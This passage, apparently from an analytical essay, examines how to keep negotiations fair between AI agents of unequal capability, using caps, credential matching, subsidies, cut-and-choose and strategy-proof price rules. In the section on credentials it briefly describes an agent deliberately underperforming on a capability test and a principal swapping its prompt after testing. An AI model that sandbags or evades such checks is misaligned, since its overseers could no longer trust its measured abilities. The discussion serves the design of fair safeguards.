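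A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. With a scaffold, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the planning notes lengthened an already long text. These results don't show what would happen if only the weaker side had a scaffold.

A ban on scaffolds would not remove the strongest model's advantage either. When GPT-5 bought a property from business students, it took 60.3% of the surplus on average, and the scaffold made no significant difference to its share.

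### Checking a cap

A party that accepts a cap will want to check that the other side obeys it. The most thorough check is a hosted session, in which a neutral platform runs both agents on its own computers. The principals provide their instructions and private figures, and the platform supplies the models, counts the tokens and blocks outside connections. Both sides have to trust the platform with their reservation prices. A party can also get around the cap by including in its instructions a strategy that a much stronger model worked out beforehand. Limiting the length of the instructions helps only a little, because the pricing rule for the camera fits in one line.

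How a platform enforces a token budget can matter as much as the budget's size. Khaleti and colleagues stopped Phi-4-mini-reasoning after 768 tokens and asked for its bid. The model recovered 42% of the calculator's lead when they asked mid-reasoning, and 84% when they first inserted the marker that ends the reasoning. A platform could therefore inadvertently handicap one model more than another while giving both the same number of tokens.

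With token metering, each principal runs its own agent, and the company that provides the model counts the tokens and signs a record of the total. This is cheaper than a hosted session and keeps the instructions private. But the record covers only one account, so a principal can consult another model through a second account or on its own computer and pass the advice to its agent.

Tokens are also a poor common measure of reasoning, because a thousand from a flagship model may contain better reasoning than a thousand from a small one, and a calculator call uses hardly any. In the bidding experiment, the Qwen models and the DeepSeek model typically used about 1,000 to 1,400 tokens, when allowed to stop on their own, on a problem that a calculator solves at once. A tight budget could even widen the surplus gap if only the stronger side has such a tool.

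In hardware attestation, a processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. The other side compares the fingerprint with that of an approved model and its settings. This can confirm which model ran, and that the software enforced a token limit, without revealing the principal's instructions. It cannot detect whether a stronger model on another machine writes those instructions or suggests the next offer.

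Outside help is easier to prevent in a short hosted session than in a negotiation that lasts for weeks. If two companies exchange offers by email, either can consult any model between rounds. A cap then depends more on contracts and audits than on technical checks.

### Matching by credential

Under matching, each agent carries a credential, which is a signed statement about its capability from a tester both sides trust. A platform then pairs agents in the same capability band. Unlike a cap, matching lets strong agents use their full ability when they negotiate with each other. The tester can also assess the whole agent, including its prompt and scaffold, so there is no need to count tokens.

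The credential should rate a model on actual negotiations rather than by its tier, because flagship models differ by up to 17.8 points. PieArena includes such a rating. Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated each model's skill from the difference between the two sides' shares, after adjusting for who spoke first and which role each model played.

Even these ratings depended heavily on the type of negotiation. Without a scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of the 13 models in negotiations over several terms but eleventh in haggling over a single price. A platform that used the multi-term ratings to match agents for the camera sale would give Claude Opus 4.5 opponents that were too strong. Some differences between models were also within the margin of error, so matching agents by broad bands makes more sense than matching them by exact rank.

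Principals may try to manipulate their ratings. An agent that deliberately performs badly on the test would enter a weaker band and meet easier opponents. Its principal could also replace the agent's prompt after the test. Attestation could tie the credential to one version of the software, but every update would then require a new test.

Disclosing an agent's identity would be a starting point for credentials, though identity alone does not show how well the agent bargains. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents should identify their purpose and the principal who authorized them, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents.

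Matching also needs a large market, where suitable partners are easy to find and an agent loses little by avoiding mismatched ones. In the example sale, neither party has anyone else to trade with, so a rule against mismatched pairs would close the gap only by preventing the sale.

### The cost of levelling down

The main objection to caps is that they equalize the agents by making the better one worse. In Liang and Xu's study, baseline pairs captured 91.0% of the available surplus, while flagship pairs captured 98.9%.

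Suppose a cap had the same proportional effect on the example sale. The total gain would fall from $14.00 to about $12.88. If the rules treat both roles alike and two strong agents would also earn $14.00, the options compare as follows:

| Agents | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Surplus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for the seller, weak for the buyer | $10.00 | $4.00 | $14.00 | $6.00 |
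| Weak on both sides (cap) | $6.44 | $6.44 | $12.88 | $0.00 |
| Strong on both sides (upgrade, before its cost) | $7.00 | $7.00 | $14.00 | $0.00 |

The cap reduces the total surplus by $1.12 but leaves the buyer $2.44 better off. In general, if the total gain is T and the surplus gap is G, the weaker side gets (T − G)/2. If a cap removes the gap but reduces the total gain by L, the weaker side gets (T − L)/2, so it benefits whenever L is smaller than G.

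A cap could leave both sides worse off if the gap were small or if the capped agents were very poor negotiators. In the earlier example where a cap cost the buyer $1, the capped agents earned only $3 each, so together they lost $8 of the $14, or 57%. But even GPT-4o-mini, the least efficient of the nine models, captured only about 14% less than the flagships.

The loss for the camera may be smaller than $1.12. Across all nine models, Liang and Xu attribute 63% of the lost surplus to poor contract terms, such as the wrong quantity, and 24% to failed deals. The camera sale has no quantity to negotiate. Flagship pairs always reached agreement, while baseline pairs failed 3.2% of the time. That failure rate would cost $0.45 in the camera sale, but failures could be more common there because both sides have private figures.

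How much surplus a cap wastes also depends on where it is set. Gemini-2.5-Flash belongs to the baseline tier but captured 98.7% of the surplus, almost as much as the flagships. The tier's low average comes from the two older models that do not reason before answering. A cap that still allowed a model like Gemini-2.5-Flash would have wasted very little.

Another reply is that capable agents bargain for longer, but this matters mainly when delay is expensive. The prompts set a cost of 10% to 60% for each round to test how agents respond to expensive delay. After that cost, baseline pairs kept 65.4% of the surplus and flagship pairs 65.3%, so levelling down loses nothing. But software can complete a round in seconds, so the figures without a delay cost are more realistic for most sales between agents.

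Liang and Xu's experiment with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini can be used to estimate the effect of a cap in dollars. The available surplus averaged about $1,561 per negotiation. Two GPT-5-mini agents captured 94.0% of it, and two GPT-5.2 agents captured 98.2%. Each principal's half, averaged over the two roles, would be about $733 in the first case and $766 in the second. In the mixed pairings, the principal with GPT-5-mini earned $621. Capping both sides at GPT-5-mini would therefore be worth about $112 to the weaker side, and upgrading the weaker side to GPT-5.2 would be worth about $145 before the cost of the better model.

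### Giving the weaker side a better agent

Upgrading the weaker agent avoids limiting the stronger one, but somebody has to pay for it. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell better planning and reliability in premium tiers, which would probably leave most people with basic agents and allow inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. They also consider ways that widely available agents might counter this. Consumer agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate, while public-good agents could help people claim benefits and deal with government offices.

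A government or platform could subsidize a baseline agent for people who would otherwise have a poor one or none. Sharp and colleagues, citing Krier (2025), describe a broader benefit of wide access. If negotiating through agents takes little time or money, people may be able to settle matters among themselves that are not worth negotiating today.

Subsidizing a baseline agent would not necessarily make negotiators equal. GPT-5-mini was quite good at reaching worthwhile deals, but it still lost heavily to GPT-5.2. A subsidized agent as good as GPT-5-mini would help people whose agents accept bad contracts, but they would still be at a disadvantage against a firm that pays for the best model. Sharp and colleagues point out that access to a model does not by itself give users a working agent, because they need scaffolding and the skill to direct the agent. People with fewer alternatives may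 also rely more on their agents, so a poor subsidized agent could harm them more than it would harm somebody who can check its work.

Some upgrades are cheap. In the bidding experiment, Khaleti and colleagues used a program to compare each model's answer with the numbers in its reasoning, and substituted the calculator's bid where the two didn't match. At 768 tokens, this raised the recovered share of the calculator's lead from 42–85% to 84–100%. Longer reasoning was also cheap, at about one cent or less per decision for the models that benefited most. But a flagship model costs more to run, and bargaining skill is harder to add from outside than arithmetic.

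In the example sale, the buyer would gain from an upgrade that cost less than $3 per negotiation. The $3 would come from the seller, so the two sides together would gain nothing. If the seller then buys a still better agent, the buyer has to upgrade again, and both spend money to stay where they were. Once this race costs the two sides more than $1.12 per negotiation, the cap at the baseline level is a cheaper way to make the negotiators equal.

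The weaker side must also be able to use its better agent. Many websites forbid automated access in their terms of service, and Pattison and colleagues describe how platforms block agents or degrade their access, often secretly. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity suggests that courts may require an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. A shop that can refuse permission could turn away the customers' agents that bargain best. Pattison and colleagues propose that users should ordinarily be able to act through an authorized agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, by the least restrictive means. Under that proposal, a shop could not exclude a customer's agent just because it obtains lower prices.

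## Protections that hold whatever the other side can do

Caps, matching and upgrades all require measuring how capable the agents are, and each new model makes those measurements out of date. Some rules don't need these measurements because they protect the weaker side however capable its opponent is.

### Three grades of protection

These protections differ in how much they promise:

- A reservation floor lets a party avoid any deal that is worse for it than no deal.
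- A share floor lets a party secure a stated fraction of whatever there is to divide.
- Skill independence means that neither agent's capability affects the outcome.

A floor is an outcome that a party can secure with a simple, known strategy, whatever the other side does. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2019) defines a guarantee similarly, as the most an agent can secure when it knows nothing about the others' preferences and assumes the worst. Experiments between agents can't establish a floor, because they show results only against particular opponents, not in the worst case.

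A party that can refuse offers has a reservation floor, and it can secure that floor just by checking each offer against its limit. The floor prevents losses but does not limit how much of the gain the other side takes.

In the earlier example, the two sides gain $14 in total. With only reservation floors, the stronger agent could take everything, so the surplus gap could reach $14. A share floor of 40% would guarantee the weaker side $5.60 and leave the stronger side at most $8.40, so the gap would be at most $2.80. Under skill independence, the two sides would split the gain evenly, as equally capable agents would, and the gap would be zero. In general, if the share floor is a fraction f of a total gain T, the gap is at most (1 − 2f) × T.

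A rule can reduce the gap to zero and still leave a party with a bad deal. If a rule fixed the camera's price at $79, a buyer who values it at $80 would gain only $1, however capable the seller. The buyer would be better off with a guaranteed minimum of 40% of the surplus, even though that leaves room for a gap. But such a floor is hard to write into a sale, because nobody can calculate a share of the surplus without knowing both sides' private figures. A share floor is easier to apply when two parties divide goods and each can judge its own portion.

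### Cut-and-choose

In cut-and-choose, one party (the cutter) divides the goods into two piles and the other (the chooser) takes one. The chooser can take the pile it prefers, which is worth at least half the total by its own measure. The cutter can secure half by making two piles it values equally. As *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out, both guarantees hold whatever the other party does.

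Suppose two photographers divide 50 rolls of colour film and 50 rolls of black-and-white. The cutter values every roll at $1. The chooser uses only colour and values each colour roll at $2, so the whole lot is worth $100 to either of them. A cutter who doesn't know the chooser's tastes might separate the two kinds of film, while one who knows them can do much better:

| Cutter's piles | Chooser takes | Worth to chooser | Left for cutter |
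|---|---|---|---|
| 50 colour; 50 black-and-white | 50 colour | $100 | $50 |
| 26 colour; 24 colour and 50 black-and-white | 26 colour | $52 | $74 |

The chooser gets at least the guaranteed minimum share in both cases, but the cutter's knowledge costs the chooser $48. Cut-and-choose therefore guarantees a minimum share but doesn't make the outcome independent of skill.

A cutter that knows the chooser's tastes beforehand has an information advantage, and a capable cutter can work those tastes out when the same parties divide similar goods repeatedly. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an identical cake arrives every round. If the chooser always takes the piece it prefers, the cutter learns from each choice which side of the cut the chooser's midpoint is on. The cutter can halve the remaining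 range each time and locate the midpoint to within 1% of the cake in seven rounds. From then on it cuts next to that point, leaves the chooser barely half and keeps the rest.

The chooser can respond by making its choices less predictable. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a chooser who sees each cut before choosing has a strategy that limits the cutter to about half on average. It also guarantees the chooser at least 1/2 − 1/√T of the value over T rounds, which is 40% after 100 rounds and 49% after 10,000. The strategy requires a sophisticated chooser. It narrows the gap by reducing the cutter's gain, but doesn't guarantee the chooser any more than honest choosing does.

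A cutter who tries to exploit the chooser also takes a risk. If the chooser in the film example turned out to prefer black-and-white, it would take the pile of 74 rolls and leave the cutter with $26. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) describes the same danger. *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2024) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, being the chooser is better when there are few goods and being the cutter is better when there are many. A rule that always makes the weaker party the chooser may therefore help that party less in a complicated contract than in a simple one.

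The floor of one half also requires the value of a pile to equal the sum of the values of its parts. Without that condition, as Bogomolnaia and Moulin note, the chooser can secure only the better share in the worst possible division. For instance, if the chooser has no use for a camera and its lens separately, the cutter can put them in different piles and leave the chooser with nothing of value.

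### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

A protocol is strategy-proof if honest reporting is each party's best choice whatever the others do. Cut-and-choose is not strategy-proof, because an informed cutter gains by making piles that it does not value equally. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, explains the idea with the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth $40 to a bidder who considers bidding $50. The higher bid changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder pays more than the object is worth to it. A bid below $40 doesn't lower the price the bidder would pay and may lose an auction worth winning, so even a more capable agent cannot improve on an honest bid.

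Participants do not always see that honesty is their best strategy. The clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs is strategy-proof for practical purposes and advises applicants to rank jobs honestly, but Li reports that 17% of applicants in one survey said they had not done so. In a paid experiment with the same algorithm, 23% of recent participants misreported their preferences.

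Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. A protocol is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a party could first depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending auction meets this standard. If the price is $30 and the object is worth $40 to a bidder, leaving now yields zero, while staying until $40 yields zero or more, so the bidder doesn't have to consider what each rival might do. In a sealed second-price auction, an honest bid may lose while a higher one may win at a good price, so the bidder has to consider what rivals might bid.

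Li tested the difference on 144 students in groups of four. In one game, they divided four small cash prizes, either by taking turns to pick or by submitting ranked lists that a computer processed in the same order. Honesty was the best strategy in both versions, but 36% of the games with lists missed the outcome that honest play would have produced, compared with 7% of the games with turns. Ascending auctions also ended within $2 of the predicted price 31 percentage points more often than sealed-bid auctions. The error rates may not carry over to language models, since the participants were people.

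Obvious strategy-proofness also means that a participant has to take less on trust. In 2017, an American regulator bought broadcast rights from television stations by offering each one a falling price, using algorithms that most stations lacked the computing power to check. Li notes that a station didn't need to check the algorithms to see that honesty was best. It only had to know that it could leave at any time, and that staying meant either selling at the current price or hearing a lower one.

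The standard misses some kinds of difficulty. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, but finding it may require planning many moves ahead. A protocol for weak agents should therefore also require them to plan only a few moves ahead.

Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li relax strategy-proofness instead in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018). In a strategically simple protocol, each party can choose well using only its beliefs about what the others want and its confidence that they are rational, without considering what they believe about its own beliefs. A protocol in which buyer and seller make simultaneous offers and split the difference is not strategically simple, because the seller's best offer depends on the buyer's offer, which depends on what the buyer expects from the seller, and so on.

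For a sale between two parties, Börgers and Li show that the strategically simple protocols are those in which one side proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses. The side that responds has an easy task, but the proposer's skill still matters. Take the earlier seller with a cost of $40 who can make only one offer. At a price p, the buyer's average gain is (100 − p)²/200, counting refusals as zero:

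| Seller's price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $44 (weak agent, cost plus 10%) | $2.24 | $15.68 |
| $70 (strong agent, best price) | $9.00 | $4.50 |
| $60 (strong agent under a $60 price cap) | $8.00 | $8.00 |

The buyer plays equally well in every row, but loses $11.18 when the seller's agent improves. The price cap in the last row is one of Börgers and Li's examples. It gives the buyer an average of at least $8 against any seller with this cost who offers to sell, but rules out sales by sellers whose costs exceed $60.

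### Sincere and sophisticated families

In 2005, Boston officials changed the protocol for assigning students to public schools, partly to protect less sophisticated participants. Until then, the city filled each school first with students who had listed it as their first choice, using priorities such as living nearby to decide between them. It considered second choices only afterwards, so a student who missed out on a popular first choice might find the second already full.

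In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) analyze this procedure when some families report honestly and others strategize. In an example adapted from the paper, Ana, Ben and Cleo compete for places at three schools with one seat each. Ana prefers South, then North, then West. Ben prefers South, then West, then North. Cleo prefers North, then South, then West. North gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo. South gives priority to Cleo, then Ben, then Ana.

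| Procedure | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, everyone honest | West (third choice) | South (first) | North (first) |
| Boston, Ana lists North first | North (second) | South (first) | West (third) |
| Deferred acceptance, everyone honest | North (second) | West (second) | South (second) |

Ana knows that she would lose South to Ben, so she lists North first and takes it from Cleo. By the time North rejects Cleo, Ben has South, even though Cleo had the highest priority there. Deferred acceptance, the strategy-proof procedure that replaced the old one, keeps every place provisional until the end. Cleo can still claim South from Ben after North rejects her, so she loses nothing by ranking honestly.

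Pathak and Sönmez show that sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their first choice. Sophisticated students do at least as well under the old procedure as under deferred acceptance, provided they reach the equilibrium that is best for them. This may explain why the leader of a parents' group that taught such strategies opposed the change. According to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, fairness to unsophisticated families was a critical argument in the city's decision.

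But the Boston procedure does not always hurt sincere students. Pathak and Sönmez assumed that schools rank all students strictly, while many real schools give large groups of students equal priority and break ties by lottery. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large markets with lotteries, many sincere students prefer the Boston procedure and many prefer deferred acceptance, and the same is true of sophisticated students.

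Sincere students can benefit from being predictable, because competitors may avoid the schools they list first. Suppose Dan and Eva each value a place at a popular school at 10 and a place at a second school at 9. The popular school has one seat. The second has two, and two other students want only that school. Each school holds its own lottery. Everyone knows that Dan will list the popular school first. If Eva does too, she has a half chance of a place worth 10, and if she loses, the second school will already be full, so she gets 5 on average. If she lists the second school first, she has a two-thirds chance of a place worth 9, or 6 on average. She therefore lists the second school first, and Dan is certain to get the popular school.

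Under deferred acceptance, Dan and Eva would each average 8, because whoever lost the first lottery could still enter the second. Here the sincere student prefers the manipulable procedure, while the sophisticated student prefers the strategy-proof one. Babaioff and colleagues compare Dan to a player who moves first and commits. The advantage depends on others recognizing the commitment, so an agent would not get it if its opponent didn't know its strategy.

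Field studies of school choice have mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, both sincere and sophisticated families did better under procedures of the Boston type, though sophisticated families gained more. In a Beijing neighbourhood, sincere students gained relative to sophisticated ones, and in Amsterdam students did better under deferred acceptance. Procedures that leave room for strategy can thus favour the weaker side, but that side can't count on this before it knows the market.

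### From closed choices to a closed gap

The case for using such protocols between unequal AI agents rests on three premises:

1. A stronger agent takes more only because it makes better choices during the negotiation.
2. A protocol can remove those choices, or make one simple choice best whatever the other side does.
3. Both agents will make that choice.

If all three hold, replacing one agent with a better one changes nothing, and the surplus gap is zero.

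The first premise leaves out what happens before the protocol starts. Suppose a rule fixes the camera's price at $60 and both sides answer yes or no. The camera is worth $50 to the buyer, but the seller's agent has already persuaded the buyer's agent that it is worth $90. The buyer's agent honestly says yes, and its principal loses $10. A strategy-proof rule makes it safe for an agent to report what it believes, but doesn't stop the other side from changing that belief beforehand. Even the reservation floor fails here, because the buyer's agent applies the wrong limit.

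Control over the agenda is another advantage that the premise leaves out. Börgers and Li describe a committee in which every member ranks all the options and a chair picks two of them for a majority vote. Each member's best strategy is to rank honestly. But suppose three members rank options A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so a chair who knows the rankings can produce any result by choosing the pair. Similarly, a fixed price of $60 does little to protect a buyer if the seller may still set the delivery fee. Events after the protocol ends matter too. Li assumes that the rules cover the whole interaction, and notes that later payments or retaliation could stop honesty from being the best strategy.

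Meeting these objections requires wider rules. A platform could fix the full list of terms and restrict contact before the agents meet, but it can't easily stop a seller from advertising to the buyer's principal.

Removing choices also removes some useful ones, which in a sale means losing some worthwhile trades. For more complicated deals, designers may not know a good rule that is exactly strategy-proof. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) studied auction rules that neural networks learn from examples and that are only approximately strategy-proof. In one auction, a single buyer valued each of two items at between 0 and 1. An ordinary search for profitable lies found an average gain of 0.014, while a method that bounds the largest possible gain gave 0.019. A rule that passes ordinary tests may therefore still allow profitable lies that only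 a stronger agent would find.

The third premise fails if an agent doesn't recognize the honest strategy or has good reason to distrust the platform. The medical clearinghouse, before its reform, and Google, in its early advertising auctions, both wrongly claimed that honesty was the best strategy, though according to Li these appear to have been honest mistakes. This problem is easier to solve for software than for people, because once an independent expert has verified the rule, a principal can replace the language model with a short program that reports the reservation price.

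A rule that is strategy-proof for a single deal may not be when the same parties meet again. A buyer who accepts the camera at $60 reveals that it is worth at least that much to them. If the platform uses that answer to set the next price, the buyer has a reason to refuse. To prevent honest answers from hurting the buyer later, the platform would have to set later prices without using that buyer's earlier answers, and keep those answers from the seller.

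## Sealed bids and fixed prices

In a sealed-bid phase, each side submits one offer, and neither sees the other's until both are in. Under one simple rule, the sale goes through if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and the price is halfway between the two. A bid of $60 and an ask of $50 would sell the camera for $55. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed sales of this kind in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

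### What sealing removes and what it leaves

In 15,000 negotiations between language models, Bergemann and colleagues found that aggressive opening offers, measured concessions and patience were associated with the largest share of the surplus. All three depend on a sequence of visible offers. A seller who starts high and comes down slowly can charge a keen buyer more than a reluctant one, because the keen buyer accepts earlier. Bergemann and colleagues also cite Backus and colleagues (2020), who studied over 25 million eBay negotiations and found that patient buyers paid less and experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

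When each side submits one hidden offer, neither agent can anchor the other with an opening price, learn from its concessions or gain by holding out. If the platform also blocks messages, the agents can't persuade each other or accidentally reveal their limits during the sale.

The seal itself is easy to enforce. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a protocol in which each agent commits to a cryptographic fingerprint computed from its bid and a random number. When the agent later reveals the bid, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint, so the agent can't change its bid after learning what others offered.

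Each agent still has to decide how far to shade its offer, which means moving it away from its reservation price to get a better deal. Chatterjee and Samuelson found that the right offer depends on the party's own reservation price and its estimate of the other side's. A more capable agent can estimate the other side's reservation price and calculate its own offer more accurately.

### Working out the best bid

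In the example sale, suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask L, and a buyer with value v is considering a bid of b. Raising the bid by a dollar wins the sales with asks just above b, each worth v − b to the buyer. It also adds 50 cents to the price of every sale with an ask between L and b. At the best bid, the two effects balance:

v − b = (b − L)/2, so b = (2v + L)/3

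An honest seller asks exactly its cost, so the lowest ask is $0 and the buyer's best bid is two-thirds of its value. The average gains follow in three steps:

1. A bid of 2v/3 covers the seller's cost with probability 2v/300. When it does, the cost averages v/3, so the price averages v/2.
2. In each sale, the buyer therefore gains v/2 on average and the seller v/6. Multiplied by the chance of a sale, these become v²/300 and v²/900.
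3. The average of v² is about 3,333, which gives the buyer $11.11 and the seller $3.70.

If both sides shade, the seller's best ask is two-thirds of its cost plus a third of the highest bid it might face. The lowest ask, from a seller with a cost of $0, is therefore a third of the highest bid. The highest bid, from a buyer with a value of $100, is $66.67 plus a third of the lowest ask. Solving these together gives a lowest ask of $25 and a highest bid of $75, so a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + $8.33 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + $25.

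In the Chatterjee-Samuelson equilibrium, a buyer who values the camera at $80 bids $61.67. A seller with a cost of $40 asks $51.67, and the camera sells for $56.67. A seller with a cost of $60 asks $65, so there is no sale, although a deal would have created $20 of value.

The camera sells only if its value exceeds its cost by at least $25. The probability of this is 0.75²/2, or 28.1%. The surplus in these sales averages $25 plus a third of the remaining $75, or $50. Including the cases with no sale, the average total gain is therefore $14.06, and each side gets $7.03.

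Compared with this equilibrium, the honest seller's gain falls by nearly half and the skilled buyer's rises by more than half. Equally capable agents would gain the same amount, so the surplus gap is the whole $7.41 difference between the buyer's gain and the seller's.

Exploiting an honest seller takes little skill. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies traders who reason only one or two steps ahead. A one-step trader assumes that the other side's offer is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. An honest seller's asks are in fact spread evenly across the range, so a one-step buyer also bids two-thirds of its value.

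More skill doesn't always help the pair, though. When two one-step traders meet, the camera sells only if its value exceeds its cost by at least $50, and each side gains $4.17 on average. Two-step traders, who expect to face one-step traders, shade less and together gain more than they would in equilibrium. A two-step seller who correctly expects the buyer to bid two-thirds of the camera's value asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $22.22. The seller then gains $4.94 on average, compared with $3.70 for an honest seller, but the buyer's average gain falls from $11.11 to $7.41.

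### The same seal with other prices

The protection depends on the price rule. If the bids stay sealed but the buyer pays its own bid instead of the midpoint, the seller's ask determines only whether the sale happens, so the seller does best to ask honestly. This is equivalent to the buyer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

A buyer with value v who offers p gains v − p with probability p/100. Its best offer is v/2, which the seller accepts with probability v/200. When a sale happens, the buyer gains v/2. The seller's cost in these sales averages v/4, so it gains v/4 on average. Multiplying by the probability of a sale gives expected gains of v²/400 for the buyer and v²/800 for the seller. Averaged over the buyer's possible values, these are $8.33 and $4.17.

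The honest seller is 46 cents better off than under the midpoint rule, although the buyer alone now names the price. Under the midpoint rule, the seller's low ask pulled the price down. For example, if a buyer with a value of $60 bids $40 and an honest seller with a cost of $10 asks $10, the seller gets $25. When the same buyer makes a single offer instead, the offer is $30, and the seller gets the full $30.

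If the buyer instead pays the seller's ask, an honest seller gains nothing and the buyer takes the whole $16.67. Letting the weaker side make the only offer therefore protects it poorly, unless its agent knows how far to mark up the price.

Finally, suppose the rules fix the price at $50 and each side can only say yes or no. The seller's cost is below $50 half the time and then averages $25, while the buyer's value is above $50 half the time and then averages $75. Both say yes in a quarter of cases and gain an average of $25 each in those cases, so each side gains an average of $6.25 over all cases.

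| Protocol and behaviour | Chance of a sale | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, both honest | 50.0% | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Midpoint, both in equilibrium | 28.1% | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |
| Midpoint, honest seller and skilled buyer | 33.3% | $11.11 | $3.70 | $14.81 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it offer by a skilled buyer | 25.0% | $8.33 | $4.17 | $12.50 |
| Price fixed at $50 | 25.0% | $6.25 | $6.25 | $12.50 |

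With the take-it-or-leave-it offer, the buyer gains twice as much as the seller because the rule favors the buyer. A better agent for the seller would not change this, so the surplus gap is zero when parity is defined as two agents at the skilled buyer's level. The fixed price removes both the gap and the buyer's advantage. An honest seller earns $2.55 more under the fixed price than under the midpoint rule, but when both sides play their equilibrium strategies, each earns $0.78 less.

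### Two limits on any protocol

The first row of the table shows the best total, but skilled parties would not bid honestly under the midpoint rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidized protocol has an equilibrium that captures the full surplus if the private figures are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges.

The example sale shows why. Suppose every worthwhile sale happened. A buyer with value v would then trade with probability v/100. A buyer whose value is a dollar higher could copy that buyer's behaviour and gain an extra dollar in each sale. So each extra dollar of value must add at least v/100 dollars to a buyer's average gain, or the buyer would misreport. Adding these amounts up from zero gives at least v²/200 dollars for a buyer with value v, or $16.67 averaged over all buyers. Sellers need $16.67 for the same reason. Together they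 need $33.33, but the sales create only $16.67 on average.

The requirement that the figures be continuous matters because, if the seller's cost could only be $25 or $100 and the buyer's value only $0 or $75, a fixed price of $50 would allow every worthwhile sale.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that in the example sale no equilibrium of any such protocol yields a total above $14.06, so the midpoint rule does as well as possible when both players use equilibrium strategies. The total in the honest seller's row is higher because that seller isn't playing an equilibrium strategy.

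A designer who cares only about the total gains from trade has a reason to exploit sellers who report honestly. According to *Bilateral trading with naive traders* (2011), a protocol can take honest traders' gains and use them to subsidize additional sales between strategic traders, and the most efficient protocol takes all of those gains.

The choice narrows much further if the protocol must be strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the other does. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only such protocols for one buyer and one seller. Someone sets a price in advance, and the sale happens if both agents accept it.

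*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) has a short proof for protocols that involve no lottery and no subsidy, and that never force a party into a loss. Suppose such a protocol sold the camera both when the cost is $30 and the value $40, and when the cost is $60 and the value $70:

1. It must then also sell when the cost is $30 and the value $70, because a lower cost or a higher value can't prevent a sale.
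2. In that case, the buyer must pay the same as a buyer with a value of $40 facing the same seller, or one of them would gain by imitating the other. The buyer therefore pays at most $40.
3. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive as much as a seller with a cost of $60 facing the same buyer, which is at least $60.
4. The missing $20 would have to come from an outsider.

So every seller's cost that can lead to a sale under the protocol must be lower than every buyer's value that can lead to one. A single price set between those costs and those values would allow all the same sales.

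Crawford gives a different argument for posted prices. If a designer wants traders to report honestly but can't observe how many steps ahead each of them reasons, only posted prices, possibly drawn at random, work for every kind of trader. A platform is in a similar position when it doesn't know how capable the agents are. In the example sale, the best posted price yields $1.56 (about 11%) less in total than the equilibrium of the midpoint rule.

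### Who sets the price

A fixed price protects both parties only if neither chooses it. At a price p, the buyer's average gain in the example sale is p(100 − p)²/20,000 and the seller's is p²(100 − p)/20,000. A firm that buys many cameras and can impose one price for all of them would choose $33.33, which maximizes its average gain. The seller would then average $3.70, the same as an honest seller facing a skilled buyer under the midpoint rule.

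A broker may have interests of its own. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) studies brokers who post one price to the seller and a higher one to the buyer, and keep the difference. In the example sale, the broker profits most by offering the seller $33.33 and charging the buyer $66.67. Both accept in only one case in nine, and the broker earns as much as the seller and buyer combined.

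| How the price is set | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Broker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral party chooses $50 | $6.25 | $6.25 | none |
| Buyer's side chooses $33.33 | $7.41 | $3.70 | none |
| Random draw from $0 to $100 | $4.17 | $4.17 | none |
| Broker maximizes its profit | $1.85 | $1.85 | $3.70 |

If the price is drawn at random, nobody controls it, but the average gain from trade is a third smaller than at the fixed price of $50, because many draws are too high for the buyer or too low for the seller.

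A neutral party needs information from outside the two traders to find a good price. *Robust double auction mechanisms* (2021) shows that in a strategy-proof protocol that balances its budget and forces nobody into a loss, the price can't depend on the valuations of those who trade. The paper also shows that posted prices are not the only such protocols for larger groups, although Hagerty and Rogerson had conjectured that they might be.

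A platform could base the fixed price of an ordinary camera on the prices of similar cameras sold by other people. Markets with many traders have other options, such as the batch auctions that stock exchanges use to set one price for many orders at once. For a rare item, there may be no similar sales to use. If the seller's real minimum were $200 and the buyer's real maximum were $300, a fixed price of $50 would never produce a sale.

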